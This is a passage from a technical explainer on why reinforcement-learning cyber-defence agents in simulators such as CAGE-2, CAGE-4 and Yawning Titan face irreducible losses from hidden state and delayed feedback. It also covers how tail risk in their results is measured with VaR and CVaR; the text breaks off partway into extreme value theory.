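# Why trained cyber-defence agents cannot eliminate severe failures: limited observability, uncertain actions and delayed feedback

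## What does a trained network defender see, do and get rewarded for?

An autonomous cyber-defence agent is a program that monitors a computer network for intrusions and responds without waiting for a person, such as by deleting malware from a machine or reinstalling it from a clean copy. Security teams already automate some of this with playbooks, which are fixed rules triggered by known signatures. A *learned defender* instead gets its rule for choosing actions from training, mostly by reinforcement learning in a simulated network where another program plays the intruder.

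Learned defenders do well on average in these simulators, but in some runs the intruder reaches the most important machine and stops it working. This happens partly because of poor learning, which better training could fix, and partly because of the conditions the defender works under. It receives incomplete signals about an opponent it cannot observe, some of its actions fail or take time, and the consequences of a mistake may show up long afterwards. Separating these two causes requires knowing fairly exactly what the agent receives, what it can do and what its designers penalise it for.

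### Reinforcement learning, one step at a time

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called the *reward* after each one, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. For example, a network defender might receive an alert about a company server as its *observation*. Its *policy*, a function (here a neural network) that turns observations into a probability for each available action, gives 30% to removing malware from the server, and a random draw selects that *action*. The simulator carries out the removal, lets the attacker move, and returns a reward, say 0 if the server is now clean and −1 if the attacker still holds it. By the end of the *episode*, a run with a fixed number of steps, the rewards from the removal onwards add up to −11. The defender also learns to estimate this total as it trains, and its estimate was −14. Because the result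 was 3 points higher than estimated, the *update* adjusts the network's weights to make removal a little more likely when a similar alert appears.

The usual algorithm in this field is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far one update can push the policy. *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (Le and Stadler, 2025) sets the limit at a fifth, so if an action's probability starts at 30%, raising it beyond 36% does not improve the training objective any further. One of the paper's training runs has 400 rounds of updates, each with 100 episodes of 100 steps, for a total of 4 million simulated steps.

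The sum of rewards is the *return*. In its general form, counted from step $t$, it is

$$G_t=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, r_{t+k+1}$$

where the *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that lie further off. With $\gamma=0.99$, a penalty of 10 that falls 50 steps later counts as about 6. (Le and Stadler define the defender's goal with $\gamma=1$, so that late penalties count in full, but train with 0.99.) The agent's aim is the highest *expected* return, meaning the average over many episodes. A disaster that strikes one episode in a thousand enters that average at a thousandth of its size, and nothing in the objective gives it extra weight for being a disaster.

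### A hidden state and a belief about it

The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, rewards $R$ and the discount factor. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

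This model assumes that the agent sees the whole state, as a chess player does, but a network defender sees only alerts and log entries. A *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP) therefore adds a set of possible observations $\Omega$ and a rule $O(o\mid s',a)$, the probability of receiving observation $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) points out that the environment includes everything except the defender, even the users and the attacker. The transition probabilities can therefore represent an attacker that follows a fixed script, but an attacker that changes its behaviour in response to the defender is harder to represent this way.

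Since the defender cannot know the state, the best it can have is a *belief*, a probability for every possible state given all it has received and done so far. Bayes' rule turns yesterday's belief into today's:

$$b_t(s')=\frac{O(o_t\mid s',a_{t-1})\;\sum_{s}P(s'\mid s,a_{t-1})\,b_{t-1}(s)}{\sum_{s''}O(o_t\mid s'',a_{t-1})\;\sum_{s}P(s''\mid s,a_{t-1})\,b_{t-1}(s)}$$

The sum over $s$ gives the predicted probability of each new state. The factor $O$ then weights each state by how likely it is to produce the new observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

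In this made-up example, a single host is either clean or compromised, and the defender starts out 5% sure that it is compromised. At each step the attacker takes over a clean host with probability 0.1, and a compromised host stays compromised. The sensor raises an alert on a compromised host 60% of the time and on a clean one 5% of the time. Before reading the sensor, the defender updates the probability of compromise to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145. If an alert arrives, the weights are 0.6 × 0.145 = 0.087 for compromised and 0.05 × 0.855 = 0.043 for clean, so the probability of compromise rises to 0.087 / 0.130, about 67%. If no alert arrives, the weights are 0.4 × 0.145 = 0.058 and 0.95 × 0.855 = 0.812, so the probability falls to 6.7%.

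So the quiet step has slightly raised the defender's belief that the host is compromised, because the attacker had another chance to get in and the sensor misses 40% of compromises. If the sensor remains silent, the belief climbs to about 8% and stays there. Suppose the defender loses 1 point for each step a host is compromised and 1 point for each reinstallation. At a belief of 67%, reinstalling is expected to recover its point within two steps. At 8% it takes about twelve, and a defender that reinstalled at every such suspicion would mostly be reinstalling clean machines.

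Nobody can compute this sum exactly for a realistic network. Le and Stadler put the number of states in the benchmark they studied at around $10^{39}$, and the computation needed for an exact update grows with the square of that number. Researchers either approximate the belief or leave it out and give the policy an observation vector. Without a belief, the policy has only the history that the vector contains.

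### CAGE-2: one defender against one intruder

That benchmark is CAGE-2, the second Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation challenge, released in 2022 on the CybORG simulator. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) gives the organisers' account of it. The network supports a factory and has three subnets. The user subnet contains five ordinary machines. The enterprise subnet contains three servers that support those machines, plus the defender's own machine. The operational subnet contains three hosts and the operational server, which must keep running for the factory to work.

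Each episode begins with the attacker in full control of one user machine, and the defender can never evict it from there. To do real damage, the attacker has to discover the hosts on a subnet, scan one for services, exploit a weakness in a service, escalate to root (administrator) access, and finally carry out Impact, which disrupts the operational server. One scripted attacker, B-line, is given the network layout in advance and takes the shortest route to the server. Another, Meander, starts with no knowledge of the network and tries to get root on every host in a subnet before moving to the next. The challenge also includes an attacker that does nothing, to test whether a defender can recognise when no attack is under way.

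The defender picks one action per step, and apart from doing nothing or running a general scan, each is aimed at one machine:

- *Analyse* inspects the machine closely for signs of compromise.
- *Decoy* starts a fake service (there are eight types) that wastes the attacker's exploits.
- *Remove* deletes the attacker's malware, but only works if the attacker has not yet got root.
- *Restore* returns the machine to a known good state whatever access the attacker has. It interrupts the machine's service, and also wipes any decoys on it.

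Eleven targeted actions on thirteen machines, plus the two general ones, make 145 choices. Timing affects whether the defender can use Remove or needs Restore. Once an exploit has succeeded, escalation to root cannot fail unless the defender gets the attacker off the machine first. The simulator carries out the defender's action before the attacker's in each step, so a defender that reacts to an alert at once can still succeed with Remove, which carries no penalty. One step later it needs Restore, which carries a penalty. Some exploits grant high-level access immediately, and Remove does not work against them.

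Published accounts of the benchmark differ on how much of this the defender can observe. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Oesch, Austria and colleagues, 2024) states that by default the defender always observes the attacker's actions. Le and Stadler, who worked from the source code and from experiments, model exploits as sometimes going undetected, and escalation to root as producing no signal unless the defender happens to analyse that machine. *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (Hammar, Dhir and Stadler, 2024) builds a formal model from the code and proves it equivalent to a POMDP, so that model also includes hidden state.

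The rewards are all penalties, and the best possible return is zero.

| Event in CAGE-2 | Reward | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised user machine | −0.1 | per machine, every step |
| Compromised enterprise server | −1 | per machine, every step |
| Compromised operational host | −0.1 or −1 (accounts differ) | per machine, every step |
| Compromised operational server | −1 | every step |
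| Restore | −1 | each use |
| Impact on the operational server | −10 | every step in which it succeeds |

Sources disagree on the penalty for the three lesser operational hosts. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the pitfalls of deep reinforcement learning in cybersecurity, gives −0.1, which agrees with the organisers' formula (0.1 per host, 1 per server), while Le and Stadler give −1 for anything in the operational subnet. Sources also differ on whether a machine counts as compromised after any successful exploit, as Le and Stadler have it, or only once the attacker has root access, as in the organisers' formula. Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *CybORG++*, a repaired version of the simulator, report that only certain kinds of exploit reliably triggered the penalty in the original code.

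The −10 penalty matters most, and it can recur at every step. Kiely and colleagues compute the reward at each step and subtract 10 whenever Impact succeeded in that step. *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025) also lists it among the penalties per turn. Le and Stadler instead subtract 10 for every step that the server remains interrupted, until the defender restores it. The two versions would give different totals for an attacker that used Impact once and then left, but the same total for one that keeps root access and repeats Impact.

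### What one missed escalation costs

Good defenders lose few points in an ordinary episode. Over 100 steps, Le and Stadler's agent averaged −12.8 against B-line and −11.6 against Meander, with standard deviations of 3.1 and 4.2. The previous leader, CARDIFF, scored −13.8 and −16.6. Both agents therefore lost between 0.1 and 0.2 points per step, roughly the penalty for one or two compromised user machines.

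Suppose that at step 60 the attacker escalates to root on the operational server, no alert appears, and the defender acts elsewhere. The defender loses 1 point for the compromised server at that step, then 11 at step 61, when Impact succeeds. Even if it realises at once and restores the server at step 62, it loses 1 more point, for a total of 13, so a single step of interruption has already led to as large a loss as an entire ordinary episode. If it doesn't restore the server until step 66, Impact succeeds for five steps and the total loss is 57. If it never notices, Impact continues for the remaining 40 steps and the total reaches 441, about 34 times the loss in an ordinary episode.

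One 57-point accident in every 100 episodes is hard to notice in the mean return because it lowers the mean by only 0.57, a small fraction of the normal spread between episodes. Tail measures such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return in the worst x% of episodes, are designed to reveal such accidents.

The accident's score depends partly on the designers' choice of 10 points. Cyber-defence researchers mostly use *dense* rewards, with many small penalties at every step, because an agent that receives feedback only at the end has little to learn from. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, warn that dense rewards can bias agents towards worse and potentially riskier solutions. It therefore helps to describe the severe outcome as an event, such as interruption of the operational server, as well as by its points.

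### CAGE-4: five defenders and a network full of users

TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, released in 2024, is larger and messier. TTCP is a defence-research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The challenge represents a military base and its contractor, with two deployed networks, a headquarters and a contractor network that controls drones. Each deployed network has a restricted zone and an operational zone, each with its own defender. A fifth defender covers all three zones of the headquarters. Nobody defends the contractor network, where the attack starts and the attacker always keeps a foothold. Each defender observes its own part of the network and can send eight-bit messages to some of the others. Each zone has 1 to 6 servers and 3 to 10 user machines, and the numbers change from episode to episode. An episode lasts 500 steps, and each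 action takes one to five steps.

Simulated users work on these machines throughout, which makes monitoring harder. Each ordinary user action has a 1% chance of raising a false alert. The seven defended zones hold between 21 and 70 user machines, so if every user acted at every step, a team would face roughly 100 to 350 false alerts per episode. Users also let new attackers in by opening phishing emails or connecting to compromised services. Real attacks can also go unreported. A fast scan of a machine's services triggers an alert 75% of the time, but a slower scan that takes three steps triggers one only 25% of the time. Users never touch decoys, so any contact with a decoy comes from an attacker.

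The team loses points when a user cannot work locally, when a user cannot reach a service, and when the attacker carries out Impact or a user connects to a compromised service. The amounts depend on which of three phases the mission is in. Phase 1 is preparation, phase 2A makes the first deployed network critical, and phase 2B makes the second critical. Each cell below gives the points lost for failed local work, failed access to a service, and attacker Impact or compromised access, in that order.

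| Zone | Phase 1 | Phase 2A | Phase 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 1 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 3 |
| Contractor | 0 / 5 / 5 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Restricted A | 1 / 3 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 3 / 3 |
| Operational A | 1 / 1 / 1 | 10 / 0 / 10 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Restricted B | 1 / 3 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 3 |
| Operational B | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 10 / 0 / 10 |

The penalty for an intrusion into operational zone A rises from 1 point per event in phase 1 to 10 once phase 2A begins. The defender can do the same damage by restoring a machine, because the machine's user cannot work during the restoration.

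*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) audited the simulator and found that it also deducts 1 point for every Restore, a penalty missing from the official tables. This penalty makes up 41.4% of the total loss for KEEP, one of the two defenders that other researchers use as reference points. In the paper's reproduction, KEEP averaged −191 per episode and the other reference defender, H-MARL Expert, averaged −131.

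*Yawning Titan*, from the United Kingdom's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, is much more abstract. It reduces the network to a graph in which each node is a machine with a vulnerability score and a compromised or clean status. The attacker spreads along the connections, and the defender can scan, harden, isolate or restore nodes. Researchers set the network, the detection chances and the rewards, so they can easily test one factor at a time, but returns from two experiments may not be on the same scale.

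### Where the field stands

Learned response policies are still at the research stage. Oesch and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet used autonomous cyber agents in practice, and in November 2026 Rice and colleagues still knew of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulators and small emulated testbeds, where real software runs on virtual machines, because no organisation can offer its production network for training. The agent learns by making mistakes over thousands to millions of rounds, each of which has to start from a reset network.

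It is still unclear how far simulator results carry over to real networks. Hicks and colleagues, reporting on a workshop of 25 specialists from universities, industry and government, divide the gap into two parts: how faithfully the simulator imitates machines, users and attackers, and how the designers translate a continuous, disorderly network into discrete observations, actions and rewards. An agent can score very well by exploiting a quirk that exists only in the simulator. Emerson and colleagues found such quirks in CAGE-2, where some decoys did not work as intended and the defender's observations missed exploitation unusually often on some hosts.

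The scripted attacker is probably the weakest part of the setup. Rice and colleagues tested the two CAGE-4 reference defenders, as released, against an attacker that gets root faster and spends more of its time on Impact than the standard one. KEEP's average score fell from −187 to −1,116, and H-MARL Expert's from −136 to −843.

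## When does a defender's failure count as irreducible?

A loss is irreducible if no policy could have avoided it, however its designers built or trained it. The smallest loss that any policy could achieve is called the *floor*. Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, define the equivalent limit for robots, and their definition carries over to network defence. Written as a loss, it is

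$$L^*=\inf_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\big(s_t,\pi_t(o_{0:t})\big)\right]$$

Here $\pi_t$ can be any rule that turns the observations received up to step $t$ into an action, and "inf" denotes the lowest expected loss over all such rules. The rule could be a lookup table, a neural network with billions of weights or a planner with unlimited computing time. A bigger network or a longer training run therefore cannot reduce the expected loss below $L^*$.

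The formula assumes that the sensors that produce the observations, the available actions, the timing of events and the attacker are all fixed. If any of these changes, the floor may change too. Calling a loss irreducible therefore means little without specifying all four.

The floor also depends on the task. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of a robot on a row of five cells, one of them lava and one the goal. It starts on any of the four safe cells with equal probability. Over five steps it earns 1 point for each step on the goal, 0.1 for each step on another safe cell and nothing in the lava. A robot that could sense its position would go straight to the goal and average 4.1 points. With a sensor that reports a random cell, it can still average 3.425, only 0.675 less, because a fixed sequence of moves, left once and then right twice, leads to the goal from every starting cell.

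### Splitting a defender's loss into gaps

To find out how much of a defender's loss is floor, one can compare the best achievable losses as conditions get worse. Let $L_{\text{full}}$ be the smallest expected loss for a defender that sees the true state at every step. Let $L_{\text{hidden}}$ be the smallest loss with the real sensors, if their signals arrived at once, and $L_{\text{late}}$ the smallest loss when the same signals arrive with their real delay. $L_{\text{late}}$ is the floor $L^*$. A trained policy $\pi$ then has the loss

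$$L(\pi)=L_{\text{full}}+\underbrace{(L_{\text{hidden}}-L_{\text{full}})}_{\text{hidden state}}+\underbrace{(L_{\text{late}}-L_{\text{hidden}})}_{\text{observation delay}}+\underbrace{(L(\pi)-L_{\text{late}})}_{\text{imperfect policy}}$$

None of the three gaps can be negative, because an optimal defender can always ignore extra information. A defender that sees everything can degrade its observations to imitate one with poor sensors, and a defender that gets its signals promptly can wait before using them.

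The made-up host from earlier is small enough to work out, with the same attacker, sensor and penalties. In each step the attacker moves, the sensor reads the host, and the defender decides whether to reinstall. These are the long-run averages:

| What the defender knows | Its best rule | Loss per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The host's true state | Reinstall after every takeover | 10 |
| Alerts, at once | Reinstall on every alert | 20 |
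| Alerts, one step late | Reinstall on every alert, unless a reinstallation has already dealt with it | 26 |
| Nothing (it has not learned to use alerts) | Reinstall every fifth step | 38 |

Suppose training produced the defender in the last row, even though late alerts were available to it. Of its 38 points, 10 would remain even if it could see the full state, 10 come from the hidden state, and 6 come from the delay. More training could remove at most the other 12.

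The sizes of the middle two gaps depend somewhat on the order of subtraction. A defender that saw the true state one step late would lose about 18 points, so subtracting the delay first would assign about 8 points to each cause. The two gaps add up to 16 points in either order.

Training can reduce only the last gap, and perhaps only part of it. If the algorithm has not yet found the best policy, a longer run or a better algorithm may help. If the agent's neural network receives only the latest observation, it cannot represent a policy that needs memory, so its designers have to change the architecture. If the simulator misrepresents the real computer network, training moves the agent towards the best policy for the simulated network, and more training can make it worse at defending the real one. Reducing the other gaps requires better sensors, faster reporting, or stronger and quicker actions.

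Nobody can calculate these optimal values exactly for a realistic network, but we can put upper and lower limits on the floor. Any policy that has been run gives an upper limit, since the floor cannot lie above a loss already achieved. For CAGE-2, near-optimal planners provide this limit. A lower limit is harder to get. Majumdar and colleagues start from the best result possible without observations and calculate how much the sensor's information about the state could improve it. In the lava example with the useless sensor, this method shows that no policy can average more than 3.5 points, which is close to the true maximum of 3.425. But their algorithm goes through every possible sequence of actions, and CAGE-2, with 145 actions and 100 steps, has about $10^{216}$ sequences.

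### Two floors in Yawning Titan

Bates and colleagues simplified Yawning Titan enough to calculate some floors exactly. Their network is a line of 2 to 50 nodes, and the attacker always enters at the same node. It attacks on 90% of steps, always successfully, and does nothing on the rest. The defender can scan the network or restore one node, and in some of the experiments it can also place a decoy. Its observation lists which nodes are compromised at the end of each step, so hidden state has little effect and the effect of timing is easier to see.

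Simulators usually calculate the reward from the state at the end of a step. If the attacker takes a node and the defender restores it before the step is over, the reward is the same as for a step without an attack, even though the intruder did hold a machine for a while. Bates and colleagues therefore introduced a *ground-truth score*:

$$\text{Score}_{\text{GT}}(t)=\max\left(m_t^{\text{intra}},\,m_t^{\text{end}}\right)$$

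where $m_t^{\text{intra}}$ is the number of compromised nodes between the two moves of step $t$, and $m_t^{\text{end}}$ the number when the step is over. If three nodes are compromised after the attacker's move and two after the defender's, the step scores 3. Lower is better, and the published figures are averages per step.

A defender's reward can differ greatly from its ground-truth score. One group of defenders earned +1 for each step that ended with no compromised node. When the attacker moved first, they collected the full 100 points in 100 steps, but their ground-truth score was 0.9, meaning the attacker had held a node in nine steps out of ten.

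That 0.9 is also the floor for this turn order. At best the network is clean when a step begins. With probability 0.9 the attacker takes a node before the defender can do anything, and the defender restores it, so the step scores 1. With probability 0.1 nothing happens and the step scores 0:

$$0.9\times 1+0.1\times 0=0.9$$

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *Less is more?*, an earlier version of the study, explain what changes when the defender moves first. With only scanning and restoring available, the floor stays at 0.9. The defender can clean up the node that fell in the previous step, but the attacker then takes one again with probability 0.9, and the step ends that way. With decoys the floor drops to 0, because the defender can place a decoy before each attack and keep the attacker from taking any real node. (If the attacker moves first, decoys do not help and the floor remains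 0.9.)

So the same network with the same attacker has a floor of 0.9 or 0, depending on who moves first and whether one extra action is available. Full observability would not remove the 0.9 floor, which is part of $L_{\text{full}}$.

### What happened when the turn order varied

Bates and colleagues then tested a "random" order. Chance decides whether the attacker or the defender moves first in an episode's first step, and the order reverses at each step after that. The attacker therefore often moves twice in a row, at the end of one step and the start of the next. The defender then also gets two moves in a row, which is enough to restore both nodes.

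Without decoys, the floor can be calculated in a similar way. When the attacker moves first in a step, the attack that ended the previous step and the new one both count, for an expected 1.8 nodes. When the defender moves first, only one attack counts, for an expected 0.9 nodes. The average is 1.35, or very slightly less over 100 steps, because an episode that opens with the attacker has no earlier attack to count. Bates and colleagues call the optimum with decoys non-trivial and do not give it.

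For each setting, 25 defenders were trained with PPO, and each was tested on 1,000 episodes. The table shows results for the 50-node network, using whichever of the five rewards tested gave the best average (+1 if no node is compromised, −1 if all are).

| Turn order | Decoys | Floor | Average of 25 runs | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker first | no | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Attacker first | yes | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
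| Defender first | no | 0.9 | 14.31 | 0.90 |
| Defender first | yes | 0 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Random | no | about 1.35 | 13.57 | 1.34 |
| Random | yes | at most 0.94 | 18.04 | 0.94 |

Under random order, the average defender let the attacker hold 14 to 18 of the 50 nodes, and very little of that loss was irreducible. Without decoys, the average loss was 13.57 nodes, of which 1.35 were irreducible and the other 12 or so were due to failed learning. With decoys, the average loss was 18.04 nodes, but one run lost only 0.94 with the same sensors, actions, timing and attacker, so at least 17.1 were avoidable.

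Another algorithm avoided most of these failures. Bates and colleagues repeated the decoy experiments with deep Q-learning (DQN), which estimates the value of each action instead of adjusting action probabilities directly. With the same reward and under random order, DQN's score averaged 1.23 over all network sizes, against 4.50 for PPO.

Even the 0.94 is only an upper limit. On a 10-node network the best run reached 0.88, and a longer line should make little difference to a defender that keeps the attacker near the entrance. The trained policies also used only the current observation. Because the turn order alternates regularly, a policy with memory could work out who moves first in the next step and might do better than any of these runs.

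The defender-first rows show that average results can be a misleading guide to the floor. Without decoys, the floor is 0.9, the same as in the attacker-first order, but only 3 of the 25 runs reached it. With decoys, 24 of the 25 runs scored a perfect 0, so the average of 0.81 must come from a single run in which the attacker held about 20 nodes.

Real attackers do not take turns, so Bates and colleagues recommend random move order as the default test. They describe the attacker as moving first in CAGE-2, but in other accounts the defender does.

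### Why not disconnect everything?

In most of these settings, a simple policy can reduce the number of intrusions to zero. In the single-host example, a defender that reinstalls at every step never ends a step with a compromised host, but it loses 100 points per 100 steps, while the best policy with late alerts loses 26.

*Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2021) models the choice between keeping a service running and shutting it down to stop an intrusion. An organisation serves its clients through a public gateway that an attacker can also use. As a last resort, the defender can block all outside traffic at the gateway, which ends both the service and any intrusion. Each step of service adds 1 point to the defender's score, and each step of intrusion subtracts up to 10. Intrusions begin with probability 0.01 per step, so a defender that blocks the gateway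 immediately is never hacked but gives up about 100 steps of service on average.

Hammar and Stadler prove that when a single defensive action is enough to stop the attack, the best policy is to act once the estimated probability that an intrusion is under way reaches a threshold. Until then, the optimal defender keeps the service running and accepts some risk of intrusion.

Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, measured both kinds of loss on a network of 37 virtual machines with simulated users. An automated attacker had two hours to break in, and the defender could shut a machine down or cut it off from other subnets. The attacker's entry machine was invisible to the defender and out of its reach, so no policy could expel the attacker completely. These are the average costs against the version of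 the attacker that explored more widely:

| Defender | Cost of the attack | Cost of the defence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 |
| Learned | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 |
| Learned, trained with false and missing alerts | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 |
| Human operators | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 |

The first learned defender prevented five-sixths of the damage from the attack and still did worse overall than doing nothing. The human result suggests that much of its loss was avoidable, although only two people faced this version of the attacker. They also read the monitoring system's own dashboard, while the learned defenders received a simplified database of alerts, so the lowest achievable loss may differ for the two groups.

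When researchers write that a defender "cannot eliminate" severe failures, they should therefore be understood to mean "cannot at an acceptable cost". If $E$ is the severe outcome and $c$ the largest acceptable expected cost of defensive measures, the relevant floor is

$$p^*(c)=\inf_{\pi}\;P_\pi(E)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{cost of defence}]\le c$$

Increasing the budget $c$ never raises $p^*(c)$. If disconnecting the network rules out $E$, $p^*(c)$ reaches zero once $c$ is large enough to allow disconnection. A certain kind of intrusion may therefore be an irreducible risk for a hospital that cannot disconnect, but not for an organisation with the same network and sensors that can tolerate a day offline.

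### A floor on the mean and a floor on disasters

Neither $L^*$ nor $p^*$ determines the other. In Yawning Titan without decoys, suppose the severe outcome is that the attacker holds two nodes at once. If the attacker always moves first, the mean cannot fall below 0.9, but the probability of the severe outcome can be zero because the defender can restore each node before the next attack. Under random order, the attacker can get two moves in a row. It uses both with probability 0.81, and then holds two nodes before the defender can respond. This opportunity arises about 50 times per episode, so the severe outcome is practically certain under any policy. The change in timing raises the minimum mean by half and the minimum probability of the severe outcome from 0 to almost 1.

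The policy that performs best on average may also not be the best at preventing the severe outcome. Bates and colleagues trained defenders in MiniCAGE, a faster version of CAGE-2. Defenders given a simple reward for a mostly clean network had fewer compromised machines per step than those trained on the standard penalties (1.29 against 1.41). Yet the attacker disrupted their operational server 0.28 times per episode, compared with 0.03 times for defenders trained on the standard penalties. Bates and colleagues think that insufficient exploration during training may explain this. They also raise the possibility that the surest way to protect the operational server is to sacrifice the enterprise servers and keep the attacker busy there. If so, no single policy could minimise both the number of compromised machines and the disruption of the operational server.

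## How is the risk of rare severe outcomes measured?

Suppose a defender plays 1,000 episodes of CAGE-2. In 980 episodes its return is −13, an ordinary score for a good agent. In the other 20, the attacker disrupts the operational server for several steps and the return is −150. The mean return is −15.7, only 2.7 points worse than if every episode had returned −13. A defender that never loses the server but is a little slow to clean up user machines could have the same mean. Telling the two apart requires looking at the whole distribution of returns, especially its lower end, the tail.

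### Measures of the tail

Let $X$ be the return of a random episode. The most direct measure is $P(X\le x)$, the probability of a return at or below a threshold $x$. In terms of losses, this is the *exceedance probability*, the chance that the loss reaches a certain size. With a threshold of −100, it is 2% here. The measure is easy to explain, but it does not distinguish an accident that loses 150 points from one that loses 1,500.

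*Value at risk* (VaR), a measure from finance, starts from a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes and gives the return that marks off the worst $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X)=\inf\{x: P(X\le x)\ge\alpha\}$$

The 5% VaR of the made-up defender is −13, the same as for a defender that never has an accident, because the accidents make up only 2% of episodes. The 1% VaR is −150. So VaR can miss a disaster if $\alpha$ is larger than the disaster's probability.

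Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages over the whole of the worst $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(X)\,du$$

The worst 5% of the 1,000 episodes are the 20 accidents plus 30 ordinary episodes, so the 5% CVaR is (20 × −150 + 30 × −13) / 50 = −67.8. The worst 1% are all accidents, so the 1% CVaR is −150.

CVaR often appears in a simpler form, which Bates and colleagues also use:

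$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\mathbb{E}\left[X\mid X\le \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X)\right]$$

This formula gives the same answer for a continuous distribution, but it can give a different one when returns are tied. In the example, every return is at or below the 5% VaR of −13, so the formula gives the mean of all 1,000 episodes, −15.7. Ties are common in simple simulators, where a perfect defender earns the same score every time.

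A form that R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published in 2000 avoids this problem:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\max_{c}\left\{c-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(c-X,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

Here $c$ is a trial threshold, and the second term subtracts the average shortfall below it, multiplied by $1/\alpha$. At $c=-13$, returns fall short by 137 points in 2% of episodes, which averages 2.74 points over all episodes. Dividing by $\alpha=0.05$ gives 54.8, and −13 − 54.8 = −67.8. Any other $c$ gives a lower value. The $c$ that gives the highest value is the VaR, so one calculation yields both measures.

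To estimate CVaR from $n$ episodes, sort the returns from worst to best, $x_{(1)}\le x_{(2)}\le\dots\le x_{(n)}$, and average the worst $\alpha n$ of them:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m}x_{(i)}+(\alpha n-m)\,x_{(m+1)}\right),\qquad m=\lfloor\alpha n\rfloor$$

The last term matters only when $\alpha n$ is not a whole number. With 25 values and $\alpha=0.05$, the tail consists of the worst value and a quarter of the second worst.

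### How many episodes are enough?

If accidents happen in 2% of episodes, a test of 100 episodes has about a 13% chance ($0.98^{100}$) of containing none, which would make the defender appear flawless.

After $n$ episodes without an accident, one can still put an upper limit on the accident rate $p$. The 95% limit is the largest $p$ that would leave a 5% chance of seeing nothing:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

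An agent that has no accidents in 100 episodes, a common test length for CAGE-4, could still have an accident rate as high as 3%. Lowering that limit to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 episodes without an accident.

Estimates based on a few observed events are also imprecise. The 20 accidents in 1,000 episodes give a 95% interval of 1.2% to 3.1% for the true rate. In *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, Silva (2026) trained a CAGE-4 defender to use Restore at most 50 times per episode and reports that it broke this limit in 0.3% of 600 episodes. Those two episodes give an interval of about 0.04% to 1.2%, a thirtyfold range. Silva also warns that so few violations show good compliance in the benchmark but do not guarantee it in deployment.

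CVaR is harder still to estimate, because it uses only a small part of the data. The 5% CVaR of the made-up defender is −67.8, but a test of 100 episodes would give one of six answers, depending on how many accidents it happened to contain:

| Accidents in 100 episodes | Probability | Estimated 5% CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | −13.0 |
| 1 | 27% | −40.4 |
| 2 | 27% | −67.8 |
| 3 | 18% | −95.2 |
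| 4 | 9% | −122.6 |
| 5 or more | 5% | −150.0 |

For large $n$, the standard error of the estimate is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}\approx\frac{1}{\alpha\sqrt{n}}\;\mathrm{SD}\big[\max(\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha-X,\,0)\big]$$

With 1,000 episodes, this is about 12 points in the example, which gives a 95% interval of roughly −92 to −44. Halving $\alpha$ at least doubles the first factor, so measuring further into the tail requires more episodes.

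Another common way to get an interval is the bootstrap, which draws new samples of $n$ episodes from the observed ones, with replacement, and recalculates the CVaR each time. It needs no formula, but it can only redraw episodes that occurred in the test. In the 13% of tests without an accident, every bootstrap sample gives a CVaR of −13, so the interval has zero width and the estimate looks certain.

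If the lowest possible return is known, one can set a more cautious limit by assuming that unseen accidents are as frequent as the data allow and as severe as possible. After 100 episodes without an accident, up to 3% of episodes might still be accidents. If an accident could bring the return down to −450, about the total for an episode in which the defender never notices that the attacker has taken the CAGE-2 server, the true 5% CVaR might be as low as −275, while the estimate would still be −13.

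### Events too rare to see in a plain test

When an event is expected once in 100,000 episodes, measuring its risk by running more episodes may be too slow. Three methods can help, but each requires extra assumptions.

Extreme value theory extrapolates from bad episodes to worse ones. Choose a high loss as the threshold, and let $Y$ be the amount by which an episode's loss exceeds it. For a wide class of distributions, if the threshold is high enough,

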